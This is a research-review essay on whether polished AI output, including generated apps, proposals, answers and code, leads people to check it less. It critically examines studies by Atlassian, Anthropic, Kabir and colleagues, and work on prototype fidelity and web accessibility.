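*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, still lists less secure code combined with greater confidence among the known risks of AI assistants. It also describes how the human's role has changed. With early chat assistants, a programmer decided whether to copy each fragment into the project, as Perry's participants did. With the most independent agents now in use, the human approves a finished outcome, such as a deployed app. Someone who sees only the finished app has more reason to judge by appearance than someone who reads fragments of code, although the survey does not test this.

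In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven student and seven professional programmers think aloud while working on their own projects for an hour each. Six of the 14 mainly used web languages. The researchers examined 2,013 actions, such as writing a prompt or pasting in code, and recorded which ones showed signs of a cognitive bias.

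The most common biases in actions involving AI were what the researchers call "instant gratification" (19.3% of these actions) and "suggester preference" (12.6%). Judging by their names, these roughly mean avoiding effort and favouring a suggestion because of its source. Programmers later undid or discarded 29.4% of their AI-related actions, so they noticed many of their mistakes but lost some time to them.

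These percentages depend on the researchers' judgement about what programmers were thinking. The paper also gives two different definitions of its headline figure, 56.4%: the share of AI-related actions that were biased, and the share of biased actions that involved AI. The breakdown by type is probably more useful than the total. It suggests that wanting a quick result is a common reason for accepting AI code too readily, even among people with at least three years' experience.

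### Well-written wrong answers

The study most relevant to persuasive presentation concerns written answers. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence and compared them with the human answers that the questioners had accepted. They found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information, a rate now only of historical interest, and that 77% were wordier than the human answers.

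The findings about how the answers were wrong have held up better. Nearly all the code examples (98%) had no syntax errors, but many contained faulty logic or used other software incorrectly. In a separate comparison of 2,000 questions, ChatGPT's answers were more formal, analytical and positive than the human ones and conveyed less about risks. People on Stack Overflow more often warned that a solution had side effects. So ChatGPT's answers looked good at first almost regardless of whether they were right, just as a generated page can have tidy spacing even if its forms don't work.

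Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, without being told which was which, and judged whether each was correct. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time, although all of them ran or tested part of at least one answer in their own programming software and seven looked up unfamiliar terms. They most often missed errors in answers that were hard to verify, for instance because checking meant running the code or reading long documentation.

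When the researchers asked programmers why they had missed errors, seven of the twelve mentioned explanations that seemed logical and insightful, and solutions that were thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relationship between knowing the topic and missing the errors. With only twelve people, they could easily have missed a real relationship.

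Trust in machines does not explain much of why these programmers accepted wrong answers. They identified the ChatGPT answer 81% of the time, yet they preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons and rated human answers as more correct (4.41 against 3.21). They were somewhat suspicious of ChatGPT but still missed many of its errors, and when they did prefer its answer, that answer was wrong 77% of the time.

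This makes fluent, thorough wording a plausible cause, but the evidence is people's explanations of their own mistakes. Someone who has just learned that she missed an error may say the answer was convincing, because that is less embarrassing than saying she did not look closely. Kabir and colleagues did not test the same wrong answer in plain and polished versions, which would have settled the question. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the same gap in medicine, where fluent, assured language plausibly strengthens automation bias, but none of the studies reviewed tested this directly.

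### Security faults in published apps

Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 apps built by vibe coding, in which more than 90% had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability can be anything from a missing security setting to a database that anyone can read, so the figure doesn't show how serious the problems were. A comparable audit of apps written by hand would be needed to show that vibe coding is to blame.

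Even the worst kind of fault is little evidence of the builder's reasons. Suppose a security researcher discovers that anyone can download the customer list of a neat-looking booking app by sending a request to its database. This shows that someone published an unsafe app, but not why. The builder may have taken the tidy screens as a sign that the rest was sound. She may instead not have known that a database needs access rules, or have asked the tool whether the app was secure and believed the answer. Or she may have known about the problem and meant to fix it after the launch.

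To distinguish these, an investigator would need evidence from before the discovery. The owner's conversation with the tool would show whether she asked about security, and a record of her session would show whether she tested anything beyond the screens. Interviews afterwards are weaker evidence because by then she knows what went wrong and has a stake in how her account sounds.

### Making people commit to a judgement first

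One remedy for accepting AI output too readily is to make people think before they see it or can accept it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. A radiologist might have to record her own rating before the AI's suggestion appears, or a developer might have to state what code should do, and how it could fail, before pasting it in. Committing to an answer gives people something to compare with the AI's. Otherwise they tend to start from the suggestion and look for reasons to agree with it.

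Bengio and colleagues report that making users think slowly and deliberately can counteract this kind of anchoring, as well as confirmation bias. They also say that how well measures against over-reliance work depends heavily on the task, the users and the setting.

Weaker measures have often failed. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, and it made no difference. Telling students during training that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce errors either. Explaining automation bias to them worked somewhat better. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after normal training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to report.

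That limitation is serious for interfaces because many of their hidden defects are omissions. When a form label or access rule is missing, there is no wrong instruction for a wary builder to question.

The effort each choice takes also matters. Beck's participants had to do extra work only if they rejected the AI's figure, so accepting it was easier. Cognitive forcing puts the work before the decision, so accepting and rejecting take the same effort. A design tool would wrongly make accepting easier if it made users justify each rejection in writing, or if it let them publish with one click but made testing a separate project.

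Results from Perry and colleagues give some indirect support for committing to a specification in advance. Participants who gave the assistant detailed instructions, or declared the functions it should use, got more secure code. But the participants chose to do this themselves, and better programmers may simply write better instructions.

The main drawback is losing the saved time and convenience that people use AI for. Bengio and colleagues warn that making people do tasks without AI could reduce its benefits and go against what users want. Skitka's students did better overall with the aid than without it, so making them work out every response alone would have prevented some errors and caused others. It seems more sensible to reserve the extra step for high-stakes parts of an app, such as taking payments or storing customers' records.

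A builder's knowledge also limits what she can check. Before seeing a preview, she can write down that a booking should reach the database and that only the practice's staff should be able to read it, and then test both. But a builder who has never heard of database permissions can't decide beforehand how they should be set, so the tool would need to prompt her to specify who should be able to see the records.

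## A randomised test of AI polish on reviewers of a proposal

Kabir and colleagues left open whether programmers would have caught more of ChatGPT's errors if it had worded the same answers plainly. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, tested a similar question on office workers. Its research group, the Teamwork Lab, wrote a proposal with two flaws, produced rough and polished versions, and measured how often reviewers noticed the flaws. The results, published in August 2026, are the most direct evidence so far that polish makes reviewers miss problems, but they concern a written document, not an interface.

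### One proposal in three versions

The lab recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers and analysed 903 after removing suspicious responses. Each person reviewed a colleague's proposal for reducing the support tickets that employees send to IT. The lab randomly assigned them an unpolished version, an AI-polished version, or an AI-polished version marked "Status: Early Draft". The lab uses "AI polish" to mean that a tool has corrected the grammar, added formatting and replaced plain words with business language.

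The proposal was to build a self-help site, but it included no plan for getting employees to use it. It also measured success by visits to the site, when the aim was to reduce tickets. Many employees could visit the site, find no answer and send a ticket anyway.

| Measure | Polished version, compared with unpolished | Polished version with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the missing adoption plan | 22% less likely | No figure published |
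| Noticing the wrong measure of success | 15% less likely | No figure published |
| Willingness to give feedback | 18% lower | Back to the unpolished level |
| Rating the draft as highly finalised | 2.5 times as likely (37% of reviewers) | 21% of reviewers |
| Rating the author's effort as high | 1.7 times as likely (64% of reviewers) | 69% of reviewers |
| Time spent reviewing | 62% more | No figure published |

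If 37% is 2.5 times the figure for the rough version, about 15% of the people who read that version thought it was highly finalised. The label therefore removed most, but not quite all, of the effect on perceived finality.

The effect on noticing flaws is harder to estimate because Atlassian did not publish the share of each group that found them. Suppose each group had 300 people and half of those with the rough version found each flaw. A 22% drop would take the first flaw from 50% to 39%, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 3 to 19 percentage points. A 15% drop would take the second flaw from 50% to 42.5%, with an interval that just includes zero. If 80% had found each flaw in the rough version, both drops would be clearly statistically significant, but if only 30% had, neither would be. Atlassian calls the drop significant without reporting a test or an interval.

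The missing adoption plan may also have been the harder flaw to notice, since nothing in the text was wrong. AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Seven errors were missed by every system, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information.

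### More time and fewer flaws

People with the polished version took 62% longer, so skimming probably doesn't explain the flaws they missed. If polish had reassured them and they had skimmed, they should have finished sooner.

The polished version probably took longer to read partly because it had more words. Atlassian also reports that people read it 31% slower. If that means 31% fewer words per minute, and the time and speed figures cover the same reading, the polished text was about 12% longer (1.62 × 0.69 ≈ 1.12). Gaps are easier to overlook in a longer document, whether or not it looks polished.

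Business language is a likely cause of the lower reading speed. "Driving self-service enablement" takes more work to read than "let people fix it themselves", which leaves the reader less attention for asking whether the plan makes sense. Gaps may also be easier to notice in rough notes, because a short list with no line about adoption looks incomplete, while flowing paragraphs with the same omission do not.

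Reviewers may have spent some of the time composing a reply. The lab measured both reading and writing time, and someone reluctant to criticise work that seems finished may take longer to phrase an objection or decide to leave it out. People may also linger over attractive things. In the 2011 phone experiment by Sauer and Sonderegger, the 60 participants took longer over their tasks when the phone was more attractive. If the 62% compares averages, a few people who left the page open could also have inflated it.

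If the wording is to blame, authors should ask the AI for plain language, whereas they should ask for criticism if the cause is reluctance. Neither explanation has much to do with readers overtrusting a document because it looks good, and the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from such overtrust.

Reviews can get longer without becoming less critical. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software work at 718 firms as they adopted AI tools. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. The code may have needed more correction, and reviewers may still have missed serious defects. But they do not seem to have become reluctant to criticise.

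### What else could have produced the result

The polished version differed from the rough one in grammar, formatting, vocabulary and probably length. Random assignment makes it likely that these changes together caused the difference in results, but it cannot show which ones did. A further version with the rough wording in a professional layout would have isolated the effect of appearance, which matters most for interfaces.

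A language model read the open-ended answers and decided whether each one mentioned a flaw. If it made mistakes equally often in every group, they would mostly have made the effect look smaller. But people may criticise a polished document more tactfully, writing "it might be worth thinking about rollout" when they would have said of rough notes that nobody will visit the site. If the model missed the tactful criticisms, the effect would look larger than it was. Researchers usually guard against this by having people code a sample without knowing which version each reviewer saw, but Atlassian reports no such check.

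It is unclear which result would have served the company's commercial interest. A finding that AI-polished documents get worse reviews does not obviously help sell workplace software, though a problem with an easy fix makes a good article. The lack of raw data is a bigger concern, because nobody outside the company can check the analysis.

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) found something similar with scientific writing in an independent experiment, *Accepted with Minor Revisions*. They paid 297 people with a computing background to edit abstracts, with a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Some received the published human abstract, and others received one that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written from the same paper. When they weren't told the source, people changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI abstracts and rated them more readable (73 out of 100, against 68 for the human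 ones).

However, reviewers accepted the edited abstracts about equally often, 71% of those that began as AI text and 73% of the human ones. The abstracts also contained no planted errors for people to miss, so the lighter editing may have been reasonable. The AI text seemed easier to read, whereas Atlassian's polished proposal slowed people down, so "AI polish" probably covers more than one kind of change.

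### Age, seniority and expertise

Atlassian found that polish barely changed how often managers and people aged 46 or over noticed the flaws, but people under 30 and entry-level employees noticed them much less often when the proposal was polished. The company attributes the difference to experience, which it calls a "firewall".

That is a strong word for a comparison of subgroups. Three age groups and three versions make nine cells of about 100 people each, if the ages were evenly spread. With so few people per cell, the test could easily miss an 11-point drop among the oldest group. Atlassian also doesn't report whether the age groups differed by more than chance. Managers tend to be older, so the two findings may largely describe the same people.

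The pattern is still plausible, because Hazra and colleagues found a similar one. People with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more heavily than the human ones, while those with undergraduate or master's degrees did the opposite. Trust in AI and experience with AI tools made little difference. This suggests that knowing the kind of work under review matters more than age or familiarity with AI. A 50-year-old manager who can find the flaws in an IT proposal may not have that advantage when she reviews her first AI-generated website. Separate evidence addresses whether experience protects programmers.

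### Sketches and finished prototypes

Designers worried about this with interfaces long before AI. In 1992, the designer Yin Yin Wong described showing colleagues a working prototype to get comments on the overall design, and hearing about its colours and fonts instead. She began turning her prototypes back into paper sketches before showing them. Researchers have since tested whether rough designs draw better criticism.

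*Effect of Fidelity in Diagram Presentation* (Yeung, Plimmer and colleagues, 2008) is the closest parallel to Atlassian's experiment. The researchers made five web forms, planted 22 design errors in each, and asked 30 students to improve them. Each student saw one form hand-drawn on paper and four on a tablet computer, ranging from hand-drawn to fully tidied, with straight lines, exact alignment and a printed font. Students had up to 12 minutes per form.

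Participants corrected fewer planted errors as the forms became tidier. They corrected significantly fewer on the tidiest form than on the three roughest, although neighbouring levels of tidiness did not differ significantly on the tablet. Yet 17 of the 30 participants liked the tidiest form best. This form was only a grid of boxes in Times New Roman, which suggests that a design can discourage changes even if it looks plain.

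Something besides looks also affected the results, because students made about 2.4 more corrections to the hand-drawn form on paper than to the equally rough one on the tablet. The researchers counted corrections rather than errors noticed, and someone may see a mistake in a neat form but hesitate to scribble over it.

Atlassian's puzzling result about time has a parallel in an earlier study, Plimmer and Apperley's *INTERACTING with Sketched Interface Designs* (2004). Six small groups of programming students revised two simple forms, one as a sketch and the other as a formal design. Groups made an average of 8.67 changes to the sketch and 6.5 to the formal design, but spent 4.4 minutes longer on the formal one. Much of that time went into aligning and resizing boxes. The students were surprised to learn that they had changed the sketch more. Polish can evidently take up effort without making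 people careless, but the groups used different software for the two versions, which may explain some of the gap.

Other experiments found no difference between low- and high-fidelity prototypes. In *Usability Problem Identification Using Both Low- and High-Fidelity Prototypes*, Virzi, Sokolov and Karis (1996) had 20 people carry out tasks on either an electronic encyclopedia or a paper imitation, with an experimenter swapping index cards by hand. On average, each person ran into 38% of the known problems with the real device and 34% with the paper one. For a telephone service, the figures were 40% with the working version and 46% when an experimenter read the prompts aloud. Neither difference was significant. According to Yeung and colleagues, Walker and colleagues also found no difference in 2002. *On the effect of visual refinement upon user feedback* (2011) reports that rough and refined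 video prototypes drew similar numbers and types of comments.

The participants' tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Virzi's participants tried to look something up, and the researchers recorded every point where they got stuck or confused. Someone who can't find the search key is stuck however good the device looks. Yeung's students inspected a design and chose what to change, so a finished look could more easily discourage them from changing it. The explanation doesn't cover everything, because Plimmer and Apperley's students did fill in the forms, and the people who watched the videos only commented. But it fits most of the results, and it suggests giving reviewers a task to carry out, such as booking an appointment, before asking for their opinion.

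In *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026), 24 product managers and designers used two AI tools to generate interfaces, one producing polished screens and the other rough ones. Participants rated the polished screens as better suited to their stage of work (a median of 5 out of 7, against 3) and better for communicating ideas (6 against 4). Some noticed their attention drifting to colours and fonts when they should have been thinking about how the screens fitted together. One designer said the tool had "framed my mindset into focusing on visual refinement".

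Participants' ratings were less worrying, with both tools getting a median of 5 for whether the screens let them focus on high-level concepts. The tools differed in how people entered requests and explored alternatives, as well as in polish. The study also planted no flaws, so it can't show whether polish made anyone miss one.

### Draft labels as a remedy

A label is an appealing fix because it takes almost no effort to add. But the labelled version in Atlassian's experiment also came with an explicit request for feedback, which may account for much of its effect. People who are told that criticism is welcome might offer more of it on any document. Testing the label and the request separately, on both rough and polished versions, would show how much each contributes.

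The published results also leave out the most important number, which is how many people in the labelled group found the two flaws. Atlassian says that the label "almost entirely negates" the effect of polish, and reports that willingness to criticise recovered. But someone can be willing to criticise a proposal and still not notice that the adoption plan is missing.

Practitioners have doubted such labels for years. Writing about interface reviews, Miksovsky (2006) argued that people adjust their criticism to how far along a project seems, and may hold back on a polished picture even after repeated reminders that it is an early sketch. This is one practitioner's opinion, so it is weaker evidence than Atlassian's randomised experiment, but it concerns interfaces and the experiment does not. Uebelbacher, Sonderegger and Sauer came closer to testing the idea in *Effects of Perceived Prototype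 Fidelity in Usability Testing*, where they varied how finished a mobile city guide seemed to 80 people. However, they examined performance, perceived usability and emotions rather than the faults people reported.

A draft label works differently from a notice that AI produced the work. People did not edit an abstract more when Hazra and colleagues told them it was AI-generated. People who use AI also have a reason to avoid such notices. Atlassian's *new research shows honesty about ai use at work is backfiring* reports a second controlled experiment, in which people were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a high-profile project if the colleague disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. The "Early Draft" label did not lower perceived effort.

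An AI design tool could easily add a label to its preview, but a builder who sees it on every page may soon ignore it, much as Skitka's students got no benefit from the word "Verify" beside every instruction. A more specific label, such as "nobody has tested this form", would at least show the builder where to look, and the tool could remove it after a test.

Tools could also make unfinished work look unfinished. Designers interviewed for *Inkspire* (2025) said that AI-generated designs looked "too complete" to build on, so they tended to accept or reject them as they were. The project responded by turning the images back into sketches. But users may resist this, since several professionals in Chen and colleagues' study found rough screens disappointing. Those researchers suggest letting people choose how finished each part of a design looks.

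### From a proposal to an interface

Reviewers could find both flaws in Atlassian's proposal by reading it, but a builder can't find an interface's hidden defects just by looking at it. Polish could still make the builder think testing is unnecessary, but the experiment did not let anyone choose whether to test.

The social setting also differs. Atlassian's reviewers were judging a colleague, and some of their reluctance may have been politeness towards someone who seemed to have worked hard. A founder using Lovable alone has no colleague to offend, and she knows how little effort the page took.

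The result applies better to a product manager who has to comment on a colleague's AI-made prototype. She may not know how long it took or how much of it works, and she may assume that it is too late for basic objections. If the prototype has a tidy booking page but no way to cancel a booking, she faces much the same problem as Atlassian's reviewers did with the missing adoption plan.

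## Anthropic's study of how users question apps, code and documents

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examines whether people questioned what the chatbot Claude gave them in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from 20 to 26 January 2026, all with several exchanges. Like a founder working alone, these people had asked for work of their own. They questioned the result less often when Claude made an artifact, meaning a self-contained product such as an app, a document or a piece of code. News reports attributed this to the artifacts' polish, but Anthropic did not measure polish.

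### What the study counted

The index draws on a list of 24 behaviours that two professors, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, developed with Anthropic to describe safe and effective use of AI. Eleven of these, such as giving an example of a good result or checking a fact, can appear in a chat. The other 13, such as being honest with colleagues about AI's part in the work, happen elsewhere.

An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, marked each of the eleven behaviours as present or absent in each conversation. The rates were similar from day to day and across six languages, so no single day or language explains the results.

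The marks themselves are harder to trust. Anthropic does not report comparing them with human readers' judgements, and a person who questions Claude once gets the same mark as one who does so ten times. In an account of letting outside researchers use its conversation-analysis tool, Anthropic (2026) warns that the categories can change with the wording of a question, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

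Such errors would matter most if they were more common with artifacts. Someone who writes "the total at the bottom is wrong" has checked the work, but the model might classify the message only as a request for a change.

### More direction, less questioning

Claude made artifacts in 1,209 of the conversations (12.3%), leaving 8,621 without. The relative changes below follow from Anthropic's published rates.

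| Behaviour | With artifacts | Without artifacts | Difference (percentage points) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifies the goal | 64% | 49.3% | +14.7 | 30% more often |
| Specifies a format | 42.8% | 28.3% | +14.5 | 51% more often |
| Gives examples | 52.9% | 39.5% | +13.4 | 34% more often |
| Iterates and refines | 94.1% | 84.5% | +9.7 | 11% more often |
| Identifies missing context | 15.8% | 21% | −5.2 | 25% less often |
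| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 | 40% less often |
| Questions the reasoning | 13% | 16.2% | −3.1 | 20% less often |

The drops are substantial in relative terms, especially for fact-checking, but small in percentage points because people rarely did these things. They are also unlikely to be due to chance. If each conversation is independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the drops are about 3 to 7 points for missing context, 2 to 5 for facts and 1 to 5 for reasoning.

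People questioned Claude less in artifact conversations even though they iterated more, which is odd because the two usually go together. Across the whole sample, people questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations in which they refined the work and in 3.2% of the rest. If those rates had held for artifact conversations, people would have questioned its reasoning in about 17% of them, but they did so in 13%. The same calculation predicts that people would have identified missing context in about 22%, but they did so in 15.8%. Simply comparing conversations with and without artifacts therefore probably understates how unusual the artifact conversations are.

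However, when people iterate on an app, they may only be refining its appearance. Asking for a smaller header and then a blue button doesn't test whether the form saves anything. Over ten rounds of such requests, a person can become very critical of the page's looks without questioning anything else.

People who made artifacts explained more at the start, so there may have been less missing context for them to point out. Anthropic does not discuss this innocent explanation. The iteration figures are some evidence against it, since people who refined their work both clarified their goals more and pointed out more missing context.

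The study also does not show that anyone overtrusted Claude. Anthropic did not inspect the artifacts for faults, so some of the people who did not question their artifacts may have received good ones. Even in plain chat, with no artifact, about 84% of conversations contained no challenge to Claude's reasoning and 91% contained no fact-check. Any effect of artifacts therefore adds only a little to a widespread lack of visible checking.

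### Three explanations and how to separate them

Anthropic suggests three possible explanations, which could all be true at once: the work looks finished, factual precision matters less in such tasks, or people check their artifacts somewhere else.

The Atlassian experiment makes it plausible that people question work less when it looks finished, but Anthropic's data are not enough to test this. A strong test would randomly assign users polished or plain versions of the same page. A weaker option would be for Anthropic to have people rate the looks of existing artifacts. If looks matter, users should have questioned the higher-rated artifacts less than others made for the same kind of task.

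Facts may matter less when users ask for apps, code or documents, which could explain why fact-checking fell the most in relative terms. Someone who asks for a birthday invitation or a simple game has few claims to verify. This explains less well why users also identified missing context less often. A booking page for a dental practice, for example, depends heavily on context such as the opening hours and who may cancel an appointment.

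Splitting the 1,209 conversations by type of product would help show whether subject matter explains the drop in questioning. A legal memo contains the same claims whether it appears as a document or as text in the chat, so if people question the document less, the subject matter can't be the reason. There is less to worry about if the drop appears only for games and invitations.

Checks made outside the conversation are the hardest to account for. Suppose a builder clicks through every screen of a booking app, makes a test booking and finds it in the database. If everything works, she has no reason to tell Claude, so her transcript looks the same as one from someone who tested nothing. Checks that find a fault are more likely to appear in the data, because people usually come back to ask for a fix.

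A small number of checks made outside the chat could account for the result. The gap in fact-checking would close if users had checked facts in about 45 more of the 1,209 artifact conversations, and the gap in identifying missing context would close if they had done so in about 63 more. But people who get a plain answer can also check it elsewhere, so outside checking explains the gap only if artifacts move more of the checking out of the chat. Records of clicks in the preview and of tests run afterwards would show whether they do, as would screen recordings like those Sarkar and Drosos used to watch programmers vibe coding.

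Different kinds of users may also ask Claude for different things. A professional programmer who asks for code may rarely challenge Claude in the conversation because she reads the code herself. Anthropic acknowledges that a common factor, such as task complexity or users' preferences, could explain its correlations. Comparing the same person's conversations with and without artifacts would control for stable differences between people, but not for differences between tasks.

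### How the result became a finding about polish

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check* is the clearest example of the stronger claim. The article also says that the more polished the output looks, the less often users check it. Showing this would require a measure of how polished each output was. The article does list Anthropic's other explanations.

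The presence of an artifact is a poor measure of polish. Artifacts include bare scripts with no visual appeal, and ordinary chat answers can be fluent and neatly formatted. Both sides of the comparison therefore mix polished and unpolished work in unknown proportions.

Anthropic contributed to the confusion. The index lists polish as one possible explanation, but its advice to users says the data show that "polished outputs coincide with lower rates of critical evaluation". Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* also introduces the "artifact effect" as what happens when AI produces polished outputs, and then explains that the data are correlational.

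ThePrint reported that only 5.2% of users could identify missing context in artifact conversations, but that figure is the drop in percentage points. The actual rate was 15.8%.

### How people say they check Claude's work

Anthropic followed up on the question of outside checks in September 2026 with *How people check Claude's work*. An AI interviewer asked 129 people who had registered for the company's AI courses to describe recent work with Claude and how they checked it. 51% described checking it against something external, such as source documents, their own data, another person or a second AI. The researchers had expected to hear mostly about reading through the output for obvious errors. Checks of code usually involved tests.

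This makes it very likely that the index missed some real checking, but how much is unknown because Anthropic did not link the interviews to people's conversations. The published results also don't compare artifacts with plain answers, the comparison that matters for the gap.

The participants were unusually keen on AI. They had signed up to learn about it and volunteered for an unpaid interview. Of the 95 who said how often they used AI, 63 used it every day. Anthropic makes no claim about how common these habits are among other people.

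Sixty-two participants named something that made checking difficult, most often a lack of expertise in the subject. Anthropic had expected time pressure to be the most common obstacle. Some non-technical participants described Claude leading them through software projects in which they could not tell good code or architecture from bad, a problem they would have had however polished the app looked.

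Participants were also less confident about judging whether work was complete (3.5 out of 5) than whether it was correct (3.7) or when it needed checking (3.9). These differences are small, but they are consistent with other studies in which people had trouble with omissions.

Asking Claude to explain its work might help people gain some of that expertise. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic experiment on coding skills, developers could keep learning effectively if they asked for explanations or used AI only for conceptual questions. If the same is true of people making apps, asking for fewer explanations could leave them less able to check their next app. However, the experiment lasted only an hour and studied learning rather than the effect of polish.

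Eighteen participants described an error by Claude that they had missed, and half of them had since changed how they worked. Some now approve each step of a long task separately, and others have one AI agent do the work while other agents check parts of it. This is encouraging, but it depends on people discovering the error, and someone who builds an app with a hidden defect may never do so.

One of Anthropic's own suggestions could recreate the problem. It is a prompt that has Claude build a reusable check for a person's work and present the results as a visual scorecard, which is itself an artifact. The scorecard must quote the lines behind each verdict, so users have something to verify, but a tidy row of passes may be just as easy to accept without reading those lines.

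People's accounts of how they exercise judgement also call for some caution. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) tested deference to AI coding agents directly by having 50 analysts complete a statistical analysis with one. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, while 77% repeated its arguments.

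The experiment suggests that people can sincerely describe a judgement as their own when an AI largely determined it. Anthropic's interviewees may have overestimated their independence in the same way, though a specific claim such as "I ran the tests" is probably more reliable than a general claim to have thought critically. The experiment did not vary polish, and following the agent was not an error, since both options were defensible.

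### Evidence from Claude Code and experienced users

Some checks are easier to see in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with an AI agent, because tests can run within the session. The index reports, without figures, that a preliminary analysis found Claude Code conversations consistent with those on Claude.ai. A larger Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This resembles the artifact conversations, where users also directed Claude heavily, and it leaves Claude to make most of the choices that a preview does not show.

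The study counts a session as a verified success if a model judges that the user achieved the goal and the transcript contains hard evidence of it. Sessions by users the model rated as novices at the task met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or better. As evidence that experts check more, the comparison is somewhat circular, because the model based its ratings of expertise partly on what people asked Claude to verify.

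The evidence of success is also weaker than the word "verified" implies. Passing tests count, but so can saving the code to the project's history or the user's explicit approval. Anthropic notes that managers may score well partly because they are more likely to say when they have what they wanted. A user who glances at an attractive page and writes "perfect, thanks" could therefore help a session count as verified, although a study of overtrust would need to question that quick approval.

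Anthropic also planned to compare the fluency of new and experienced users. The closest result is in its March 2026 Economic Index report, which found that people who had joined at least six months earlier refined their work more and delegated less than newer users (Anthropic, 2026). Their conversations were about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed, after controlling for task, model and country. However, Claude judged whether the conversations succeeded, and people who had bad experiences may have left before six months. The report did not measure whether anyone checked the results.

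The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that people give it more freedom as they gain experience. Experienced users may have learned where the agent is reliable, which would be calibrated trust, or they may have grown tired of approving its actions.

Checking everything may soon be impossible anyway. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Most builders produce far less than Anthropic's staff, but as their output grows, lack of time could become as serious a barrier to checking as lack of expertise.

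## Novice developers who checked the look of a page and missed its accessibility

When Anthropic asked people what made Claude's work hard to check, they most often named a lack of expertise. Accessibility, meaning whether people with disabilities can use an interface, shows the effects of that lack. Many accessibility faults can't be seen by looking at the page. Researchers have watched developers work on the same pages with and without AI.

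### What an accessible page needs

Developers usually judge accessibility against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Four of the requirements matter most here:

- Colour contrast: text has to stand out from its background, by a ratio of at least 4.5:1 for normal text and 3:1 for large text.
- Form labels: each field needs one in the code, such as "email address".
- Link text: "opening hours" tells a blind visitor where a link leads, while "click here" does not.
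- Text alternatives: an image that carries information needs a written description in the code.

Human developers often get these wrong. The accessibility organisation WebAIM scans the home pages of the million most popular websites every year. WebAIM (2025) found low-contrast text on 79.1% of them, images without text alternatives on 55.5%, and unlabelled form fields on 48.2%.

A missing image description can escape both a glance and an automated checker. Suppose a dental practice's website has a photo of its step-free entrance:

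```html
<img src="entrance-ramp.jpg" alt="">
```

The `alt` attribute holds the photo's description, which is empty here. Sighted visitors still see the photo, but a screen reader skips it because an empty description is the correct way to mark an image as decoration. A rule-based checker accepts it for the same reason, though it would have reported an error if the developer had left out `alt`. Adding an empty `alt` removes that error without telling a blind visitor about the ramp.

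### Sixteen developers and four tasks

In *CodeA11y*, Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to change the code of two real websites, BBC News and the site of the software project Kubernetes. Almost all were students. Ten had worked as programmers for several years, counting internships, but 14 did not know the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG).

Each person did two tasks on one site with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside a programming editor, and two on the other site without AI. The researchers told participants that the study was about the usability of AI programming assistants and did not mention accessibility, although every task required it.

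| Task | Unstated requirement | What earned the top rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a button's visibility | Colour contrast | Enough contrast in every state, including under the mouse pointer |
| Add a subscription form | Form labels | Labels and keyboard navigation |
| Add a "Top Stories" section | Link text | Links that describe where they lead |
| Improve images for search engines | Text alternatives | Descriptions with at least three of four required details |

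None of the participants asked Copilot for accessible code, not even the two who knew the accessibility guidelines. The participants' requests were about appearance and function, such as "add a gray background to the subscription form".

The image task came closest to an accessibility request, because image descriptions also help search engines. In one exchange, Copilot supplied code with a placeholder for the description and a note that the user had to replace it. Some participants pasted such code without filling in the placeholder and submitted images with empty descriptions. Others deleted form labels that Copilot had written. Copilot sometimes helped, for instance by adding proper labels that followed a pattern elsewhere on the site.

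Overall, accessibility did not differ significantly between the two conditions. With only eight people per task in each condition, the study could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction.

### Lack of knowledge or too much trust

The participants checked their work. Even with Copilot, they spent about 40% of their time outside the editor, searching the web or looking at the rendered page. Mowar and colleagues conclude that novices critically evaluate the parts of AI output they care about, such as visual details, but overlook parts they know less about, such as accessibility.

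These developers probably never judged whether a blind visitor could use a page, because they considered it finished once it looked right and worked. Being misled by polish is a different mistake, in which a developer sees a tidy form and concludes that a blind visitor could use it. The study did not vary how finished the pages looked, so it can't show whether a rougher page would have made anyone check further.

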